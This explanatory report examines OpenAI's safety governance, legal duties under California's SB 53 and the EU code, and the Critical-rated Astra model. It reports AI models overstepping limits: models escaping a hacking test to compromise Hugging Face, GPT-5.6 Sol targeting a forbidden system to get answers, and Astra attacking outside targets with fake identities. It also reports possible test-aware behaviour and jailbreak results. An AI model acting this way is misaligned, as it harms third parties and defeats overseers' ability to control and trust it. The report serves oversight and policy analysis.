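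The public might not learn that OpenAI's leadership had overruled an objection from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). For a major release, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each Tracked Category and its reasons for releasing the model. It must also describe the safeguards if the model is beyond the High threshold. But OpenAI could give only arguments that the safeguards are good enough, without mentioning the SAG's objection. OpenAI also promises to disclose other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy", but an objection that leadership overruled was, almost by definition, not decisive. This duty to publish doesn't apply if OpenAI keeps developing a Critical model without releasing it.

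OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed any case in which leadership overruled the SAG, but under these rules that is only weak evidence that it has never happened. The outside assessors who began work inside OpenAI in November 2026 may eventually make such disagreements easier to see, since OpenAI's protocol for their pilot covers dispute resolution and publication.

### The board's committee

OpenAI created the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Its original members included Altman and several employees, among them Aleksander Mądry, then head of Preparedness. That September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired US Army general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole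 Seligman.

This was an improvement in one important way, because Altman no longer sat on a committee that oversaw his own decisions. But it also left nobody on the committee who worked on the tests. The SSC would learn about them from company leaders, who were to brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, and from regular contact with the safety and security teams.

OpenAI also announced in 2024 that the SSC, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Fortune described this in November 2025 as the authority to halt releases. The framework entitles the SSC to "visibility into processes" and allows it to review decisions and require information, but gives the board the power to reverse a decision. OpenAI has since agreed with two state attorneys general that the committee can halt releases, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a report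 by critics of the company's restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not updated the framework to match.

The SSC's position is weaker while a model is still in development, because its stated power to delay or halt covers releases. The board has a broader power to reverse decisions, which could presumably extend to a decision to keep training a Critical model. But the board would have to know about that decision first, and the promised briefings concern major releases. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about OpenAI's earlier containment failures before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that the SSC would oversee its investigation.

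Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial is good evidence that the SSC has used its power over releases, and the best public evidence that anyone other than the chief executive can hold one up. He said the committee had formally requested delays twice, that its requests for information or data had ended up delaying models on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback. It is not known which models the SSC delayed or why, so the two formal requests may have had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

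The committee's members are part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI could have assigned such staff without announcing it, but testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, also suggests that it had not. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". A part-time committee without its own analysts has to rely heavily on evidence from OpenAI's employees.

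The two boards also overlap. When Not For Private Gain compared them, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC, which Kolter still chaired. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and is a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has worked on evaluating frontier models. In his government job, he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI.

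Christiano is likely to be a demanding overseer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can check OpenAI's releases and system cards, but not what the SAG advised or how leadership responded. They learned of the SSC's two formal requests from testimony in a lawsuit.

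### Emergencies

If a severe risk develops quickly, OpenAI can ask the SAG to review a report urgently, and the SAG's chair should coordinate an immediate response with leadership. The framework sets no deadline for this. It also does not require anyone to stop the dangerous activity while the SAG considers the report, unless another rule, such as the one for Critical models, requires it.

OpenAI added a faster procedure in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an automated system now monitors training and evaluations in which the company's more capable models use tools. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

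This gives employees on duty the authority to stop part of a model's development and makes stopping the default when they are unsure. On 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity by AI agents to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. Under the new procedure, they would have needed to show that the alarm was false. OpenAI did not specify who can authorise a restart.

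The same post described a slowdown in training without mentioning the SAG or the SSC. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the planned rewrite of the framework yet. The 2025 version requires a review at least once a year but describes an update only as "potential", so its age alone does not prove that OpenAI missed a deadline.

### The duties OpenAI gave the Preparedness team in 2023

The 2023 framework had a section on "tasking the Preparedness team with on-the-ground work". OpenAI wanted a dedicated team for preparedness research and monitoring, and the framework assigned duties to the Preparedness team by name. The table compares those duties with the 2025 text.

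| Duty | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Design and run capability tests | Preparedness team | "Our team" or "we" |
| Look for new kinds of catastrophic risk | Preparedness team | "We" review the categories, and the SAG receives the results for Research Categories |
| Keep the definitions of risk levels up to date | Preparedness team | "We" maintain the threat models and thresholds, and the SAG approves the threat models |
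| Forecast changes in risk and give early warning | Preparedness team | No team named, though the SAG recommends longer-term investments |
| Report monthly to the SAG, leadership and the board | Preparedness team | No monthly report, but the SAG receives a report on each covered model |
| Collect other teams' proposals for safeguards | Preparedness team | "We" compile the Safeguards Report |
| Request an urgent SAG review | Preparedness team | "We" |
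| Manage safety drills | Preparedness team, with the SAG calling for a drill at least yearly | OpenAI "deprioritized" drills in favour of continuous testing |
| Coordinate independent audits | Preparedness team, with the Trustworthy AI team | No general audit duty, but outside testing when OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |

The 2025 version of the framework assigns no duties to the Preparedness team. It gives specific responsibilities to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), leadership and the board's committee, and leaves most of the practical work to an unspecified "we". OpenAI could still have given that work to the Preparedness team.

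OpenAI made this change quite suddenly. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) still described a preparedness team that identified, forecast and quantified potential catastrophic risks. The new framework, published two months later, includes the decision on drills in its list of key changes, but not the removal of the team's named duties.

Another change makes it easier for leadership to overrule advice without the board noticing. Under the 2023 version, the SAG's chair had to send each case, with proposed next steps and the reasons for them, to leadership and share it with the board and the Preparedness team, so the board would have known what the SAG advised even if leadership rejected it. That version also committed OpenAI to giving the board appropriate documentation without being asked. The 2025 version sends the SAG's recommendations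 to leadership, with no commitment to copy them to the board.

Even in 2023, the Preparedness team could not stop a release. Leadership was the "default decision-maker on all decisions", and the rule against a filibuster was already in place. But TNW also argued that outsiders could point to a named team afterwards. This was partly true of the 2023 version, because if OpenAI had missed a danger, outsiders would have known which team was supposed to warn of it.

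### Which promises a disbanding would break

Disbanding the Preparedness team would not by itself have broken any commitment in the framework in force in July 2026. OpenAI would still have had to test its models, submit the results to the SAG, put safeguards in place and publish information about major releases. The SSC would have kept its powers. Under the 2023 version, disbanding the team would have broken the commitment to a dedicated team, and OpenAI would have had to reassign nearly all the duties in the table or rewrite the document.

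OpenAI's more recent *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European requirements, does list the head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to the document. The SAG, the head of safety systems, the general counsel and several others may also do so. The head of Preparedness is not required to make proposals, so the process could continue if the post were vacant. But the listing shows that OpenAI still treated the post as a regular part of its governance two months before Scandinaro's reported move.

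The commitments most at risk are those that depend on having enough skilled people. Leadership is responsible for resourcing the framework, but OpenAI sets no minimum staff, budget or testing time. Three people could run the automated tests in two days, or 12 people could spend a month trying to draw out everything the model can do. Either group could submit a Capabilities Report, but the larger group would be much more likely to find a dangerous ability. If the SAG noticed what was missing, it could ask the smaller group for more work.

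Research on new risks could suffer in the same way. OpenAI promises to keep developing its threat models for the Research Categories, but it could technically keep that promise with one part-time researcher. If the July 2026 change left fewer people doing this work, OpenAI would probably have worse evidence at every later stage without obviously breaching the framework.

OpenAI replied in August that its research leaders all report to Saachi Jain. This is consistent with the 2025 text, under which the SAG oversees the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader". OpenAI didn't say in that reply whether the same number of people are doing the work or whether they have enough time. Obsolete had asked OpenAI about testing time in April 2025, after the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI's safety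 practices "continue to be really rigorous" and referred Obsolete to the new framework, which has no minimum testing time.

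## Which safety commitments the law can enforce

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, so a promise a company once made voluntarily can now be a legal duty. The state does not require any developer to have a team for catastrophic risks. OpenAI has also signed a European code of practice and reached agreements with two state attorneys general. How much of its safety policy is binding depends partly on which document it chose to give the regulators.

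### The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In it, OpenAI designates the document as both the safety framework California requires and the public summary of a longer framework the company keeps under the European code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

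The new document covers cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and it calls its new approach to it exploratory and has not set risk tiers. For cyberattacks and biology, the upper two of the three tiers have almost the same wording as the framework's High and Critical thresholds. The bar for severe harm is much lower than the framework's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

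OpenAI's duties under the document are weaker, though. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework, with no rule that OpenAI must stop development at the top tier. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, and the document mostly applies to models OpenAI has released, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models used internally. The criticism about stopping development is slightly too strong, because OpenAI writes that it may approve continued development where the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that it shouldn't approve it otherwise, but an implied limit is much easier to dispute than an explicit requirement to stop.

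The section on responsibility names two companies and no individuals. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the European Union, where its board of directors oversees the risks. The section refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases.

It is unclear whether California can also enforce the Preparedness Framework. The state's law defines a safety framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which fits the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together describe" its practices. But OpenAI could reply that it designated only one of them, which seems the simpler reading. Even if the Preparedness Framework isn't binding, OpenAI might break the law by falsely announcing that it had followed it, because the law also prohibits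 false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers of these models whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

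These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including their danger thresholds, their use of outside assessors and the internal governance for carrying out the framework. The state does not set a standard for the contents, so a developer that promises little can still comply fully. Promising more increases a developer's legal risk, which is a reason to write a separate, narrower document for regulators.

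A developer must review its framework every year. It can make a "material modification" without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out.

A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and can do so in a system card. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these internal-use summaries through a records request.

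Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage;
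- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least quarterly.

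SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on an ordinary product team who found a dangerous result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

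The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of OpenAI's valuation in May 2026, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The fine alone is unlikely to deter the company, but a lawsuit could force it to hand over internal documents, and losing would be embarrassing.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, the date of its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). Altman said it was the first model to reach the High level in cybersecurity. The watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

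OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It argued that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said its tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, indicated that this model lacked such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card.

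The Midas Project also said that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the text was ambiguous. OpenAI's position on autonomy was also weaker than it sounded, because the company admitted it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitutes.

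OpenAI's best defence is probably that its framework is ambiguous. A developer that writes its own rule can credibly claim to know what it meant, and a court might hesitate to penalise a plausible reading. But if courts always accepted the developer's reading, the duty to follow a published framework would barely constrain developers. SB 53 excuses a false statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

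The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any result since. The Midas Project can't bring the case itself. A similar complaint would be harder to make now, because OpenAI promises only "appropriate" measures in its Frontier Governance Framework, which doesn't specifically require misalignment safeguards when a model becomes good at hacking.

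### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, apparently without triggering the reporting requirement in California's SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the attack didn't kill or injure anyone or cause catastrophic damage, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

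The second reason is less certain than the first. SB 53 excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure how well the models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. If the models used deception to get around its controls, the attorney general could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, but he would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

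OpenAI asked for a stricter law on 21 August. As Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, it wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents while training or evaluating them. It proposed limiting the definition of such incidents to conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not obviously cover a model that took over OpenAI's own servers and stopped there.

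The state acted without waiting for an amendment. Attorney General Rob Bonta had been building his office's AI expertise since at least February, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of September, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued OpenAI on Monday 16 November, as Holtzclaw (2026) reported in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*.

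Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). SB 53 leaves the state's other legal remedies intact, so California can sue over an incident even if OpenAI had no duty to report it.

### SB 53 in December 2026

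*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, states that SB 53 remains in force and that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report describes the law as a way of collecting evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose it, and government bodies check what they disclose. The checking is less developed than the disclosure. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two newer Californian laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to be audited.

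On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended going much further. Under the proposals in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training and before release. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would have to pass these recommendations into law. Moses notes that Californian bills usually take effect the following January unless lawmakers use a faster route, and that a US Justice Department task force is targeting the state's AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

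### The European code on responsibility and resources

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harms to public safety. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act.

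One of the code's commitments is directly relevant to a reorganisation. Signatories promise to define clear responsibilities for systemic risk at every level of the organisation and to give the people responsible adequate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. They also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. SB 53 has no equivalent rule on resources. If OpenAI had signed such a commitment in 2023, the Superalignment team could have cited it when managers refused its requests for more chips.

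The code divides responsibility into four roles. Somebody, such as a board committee, oversees the risks. Senior managers own the risks that their parts of the business create, and can delegate some of that responsibility to the heads of particular research areas. Another executive supports and monitors the work, and somebody else provides assurance, usually through internal audit. A company doesn't need a single preparedness team to fill these roles. OpenAI's August 2026 arrangement, with separate research leaders for separate risks, looks rather like the delegated ownership the code describes.

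The July merger of safety and research fits the code less well. In the arrangement the code presumes adequate, the executive who supports and monitors risk management should not also run research or product development. Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, would not meet that condition. OpenAI may have given the support and monitoring role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer. It would have to describe how it assigned the role in its full framework, which the European Commission's AI Office can see but the public can't.

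The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Marchetti, in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, noted in May that enforcement was roughly ten weeks away. The office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce the model's risks. In a serious case, the Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a hypothetical turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than California's $1 million.

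However, the Commission fines developers for breaking the Act, and not following the code doesn't automatically violate the Act. A developer can try to show that it met the Act's requirements in another way.

In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat companies that signed the European code as compliant with the state's rules. California's legislators did not accept this. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to recognise equivalent rules only for incident reports, and only if those rules are federal, so OpenAI has to satisfy both the European code and California's law.

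### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI's other binding commitments come from its 2025 restructuring. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to object to its new for-profit company. Under the memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) keeps the authority to halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI's nonprofit must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to that authority.

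The memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when dealing with safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same condition and adds a broader one, that OpenAI will give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

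California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. The memorandum has no schedule of fines, so a judge would have to decide on a remedy. The state would also have difficulty proving that directors had considered money. They could say that releasing a model quickly served OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, which is broad enough to make that plausible.

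OpenAI's for-profit company had to sign a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee may have been entitled to approve the July 2026 change if reorganising the people who test models counts as such an action, but not if the right covers only decisions about particular models. OpenAI has not published the contract. It also has not explained how it interprets "safety and security", which Not For Private Gain has criticised.

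### The July 2026 change under each rule

The table applies these rules first to the Financial Times's account and then to the one in Engadget's update, in which the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro stopped being head of Preparedness.

| Rule | If OpenAI disbanded the team | If only the head changed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, following the framework | No violation unless promised work stopped | No violation |
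| SB 53, publishing material changes | Required only if OpenAI materially changed the framework | The same |
| SB 53, incident reports | Nothing to report | Nothing to report |
| SB 53, false statements | The denial might be a violation | No violation |
| European code | Update the written allocation of responsibility if it is out of date, and possible breach if roles or resources are inadequate | Update only if the allocation names the post |
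| California memorandum | No notice if the SSC's authority is unchanged, but the SSC may have had to approve | Probably nothing |
| Delaware conditions | Notice arguable but unlikely | Probably nothing |

The entries for publishing changes are the same because the 30-day rule applies to changes in the framework, not in the organisation. If OpenAI abolished the post of head of Preparedness, it would eventually have to correct the Frontier Governance Framework's list of people who may propose updates, but few lawyers would call that a material change.

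Delaware's condition is broader, but "corporate governance" normally means boards, voting rights and senior officers, so it would not usually cover a team several levels below the chief executive. The attorneys general may have learned of the change anyway. Under the California memorandum, senior company staff are available to the attorney general's office at private quarterly meetings, and OpenAI must supply timely information about its operations.

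OpenAI's denial may carry more legal risk than the reorganisation. SB 53's ban on false statements covers more than formal documents, so it could apply to what a spokesperson told journalists. To prove a violation, the attorney general would have to show that the denial was materially false or misleading and concerned the management of catastrophic risk. He would have a reasonable case if every member of the team had moved to another group under another manager, but if the specialists still worked together without a head, OpenAI could say its use of "team" was honest and reasonable. An investigation would at least produce the organisation charts that could settle the question.

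Compliance with the European code would depend largely on how well the new arrangement works. If OpenAI disbanded the team but gave each research leader ten specialists and plenty of computing power, and told all of them who was responsible for risks that cross their fields, it could comply better than if it kept a nominal team of three people without enough chips. If nobody was responsible for those risks, OpenAI could be in breach even if its denial was true.

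Members of the Preparedness team would probably still qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protection if they moved to other groups but still assessed these risks. The law does not list journalists among the people to whom they can safely report, so if the Financial Times's sources came from the team, SB 53 did not protect them when they spoke to the newspaper. They would have much more protection if they gave the same account to the attorney general, provided they had reasonable cause to believe that it revealed a violation or a specific and substantial danger.

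## Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical

About a week after the July 2026 change, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without human help. No earlier OpenAI model had come this close to the Critical threshold, so the company had to use the strictest part of its Preparedness Framework for the first time. OpenAI was also still fixing the weaknesses behind an attack its models had carried out in July.

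### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began during a safety test in which OpenAI was running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, on a benchmark of hacking skills. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse so that the test would measure what they could do. The models got out of the test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

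Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed the attack about a week before OpenAI named its own models as the cause. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and promised to take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to underestimating the model's abilities. At the time, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on models its staff were using and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It didn't monitor every test in which a model could use tools. In September, OpenAI added that, based on tests it ran after the attack, the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented it. So OpenAI probably had adequate safeguards in July but had not applied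 them to a test of hacking ability, which used models it had deliberately made less likely to refuse requests.

The attack happened before the end of July, while Dylan Scandinaro was still head of Preparedness, so his leaving the post can't explain it. If anything, the attack counts against the old arrangement, since the Preparedness team's original job included forecasting what new models could do. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

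### From the warning to the release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out Astra being Critical in cybersecurity. The conclusion followed several days of tests and some expert assessments. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI said it was introducing stricter controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and encryption of the model's weights. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them, and let the rest continue. It also told the White House that the release would be late, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios said this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber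 concerns. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but withdrew that promise in February 2026.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and developers reward the attempts they want it to repeat. Modern models get much of their skill at long tasks, such as hacking, from this stage of training. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other Astra and cyber-related workloads.

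OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to strengthen the company's training systems. OpenAI had told reporters in August that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident specifically. Forlini described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns, and presented it alongside the framework's commitment to stop development at the Critical threshold. That could suggest the Critical warning prompted the pause, but OpenAI has not published the dates, and the pause could have begun before anybody suspected that Astra was Critical.

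The largest run restarted on 28 August, three weeks after the warning. It was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back did not delay the upcoming version. However, other training for the upcoming version had stopped during the two-week pause. OpenAI kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the public version refuses advanced security work, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI initially gave a small group of testers access to the model's fuller abilities, and planned to extend that access to security professionals through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. The release came 27 days after the first public warning.

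### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at its lowest reasoning setting. The test is built from 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable code, a short description of the problem and the fix, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. It gets partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit if any of five attempts succeeds.

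OpenAI did not fully trust this result because the flaws were old enough that they could have been in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different published one. OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on this test was 31.5%, according to OpenAI's system card, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family.

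Some of the fall from 100% to 31.5% comes from a difference in scoring, so it does not prove that memorisation explained most of the first score. ExploitBench counts the best of five attempts, whereas the 31.5% must be an average over repeated attempts, because 31.5% of 20 flaws is 6.3, which is not a whole number. If Astra had a 31.5% chance on every attempt at every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts about 85% of the time. The true figure would be lower because real flaws vary in difficulty.

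Neither test measures the ability in the framework's definition, which is finding unknown flaws in many hardened systems and building attacks on them without human help. (Astra did find and use two unknown flaws during the newer test, though this was not part of the task.) The assessments by OpenAI's security experts are closer. The experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, and supervised it for safety, but were not allowed to offer ideas.

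Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

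These results on real software are impressive, but they cover only two targets, while the threshold refers to "many", and the request to adapt the browser attack was a small human intervention. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, found a clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

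OpenAI could probably have used Irregular's results to argue for a rating of High and avoided the extra duties that apply to Critical models during development. It chose the stricter rating, and later evidence supports that choice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The tests had safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra starting access.

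### The evidence that the safeguards worked

OpenAI had to guard against both misuse of Astra and harmful actions by Astra itself. OpenAI's most quoted figure on misuse is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage. Attacker models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly. To guard against the possibility that Astra might simply have learned to recognise the style of the attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used to generate Astra's training data.

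Even so, about one request in 12 got through, and a determined attacker can keep trying. That figure covers only the model's own refusals. In the public product, separate systems also scan conversations and block dangerous answers. Four outside companies attacked the model with these defences in place and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search, which could read the model's private reasoning, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company says it fixed them.

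The access limits seem to make more difference than any of this. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate an attack on a known type of flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. The second figure is high by design, because defenders need to check whether a flaw is dangerous before they decide how urgently to fix it. Much of Astra's safety therefore depends on who gets into the programme and whether somebody can steal a member's account. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

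OpenAI tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user by recreating the incentive behind the Hugging Face attack. It took the hardest problems from the benchmark involved in that attack and put a copy of the answers in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the forbidden system in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately.

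On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to warn against reading too much into the zero result. The test used only two planted systems and one unusual kind of task. OpenAI had not trained Astra on traps like these, though it had penalised cheating in many other tasks. The model's written reasoning also included much speculation about whether the problem was deliberately impossible, so some of its restraint may have come from suspecting a test.

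The UK AI Security Institute studied a similar question and got a different result. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It created fake identities and tried to slip malicious code into other people's software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500.

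The model OpenAI called its most aligned showed much the same kind of behaviour as was seen in July. This might be less alarming than it looks, because Astra often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, and it may attack only when that suspicion is correct. The institute was not confident in that explanation. In earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

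The two sets of results are compatible if Astra respects clear boundaries far better than vague ones. That would be fairly good news for OpenAI's own research, where staff can write precise rules and cut the internet connection, but less reassuring for customer use, because customers write instructions less carefully.

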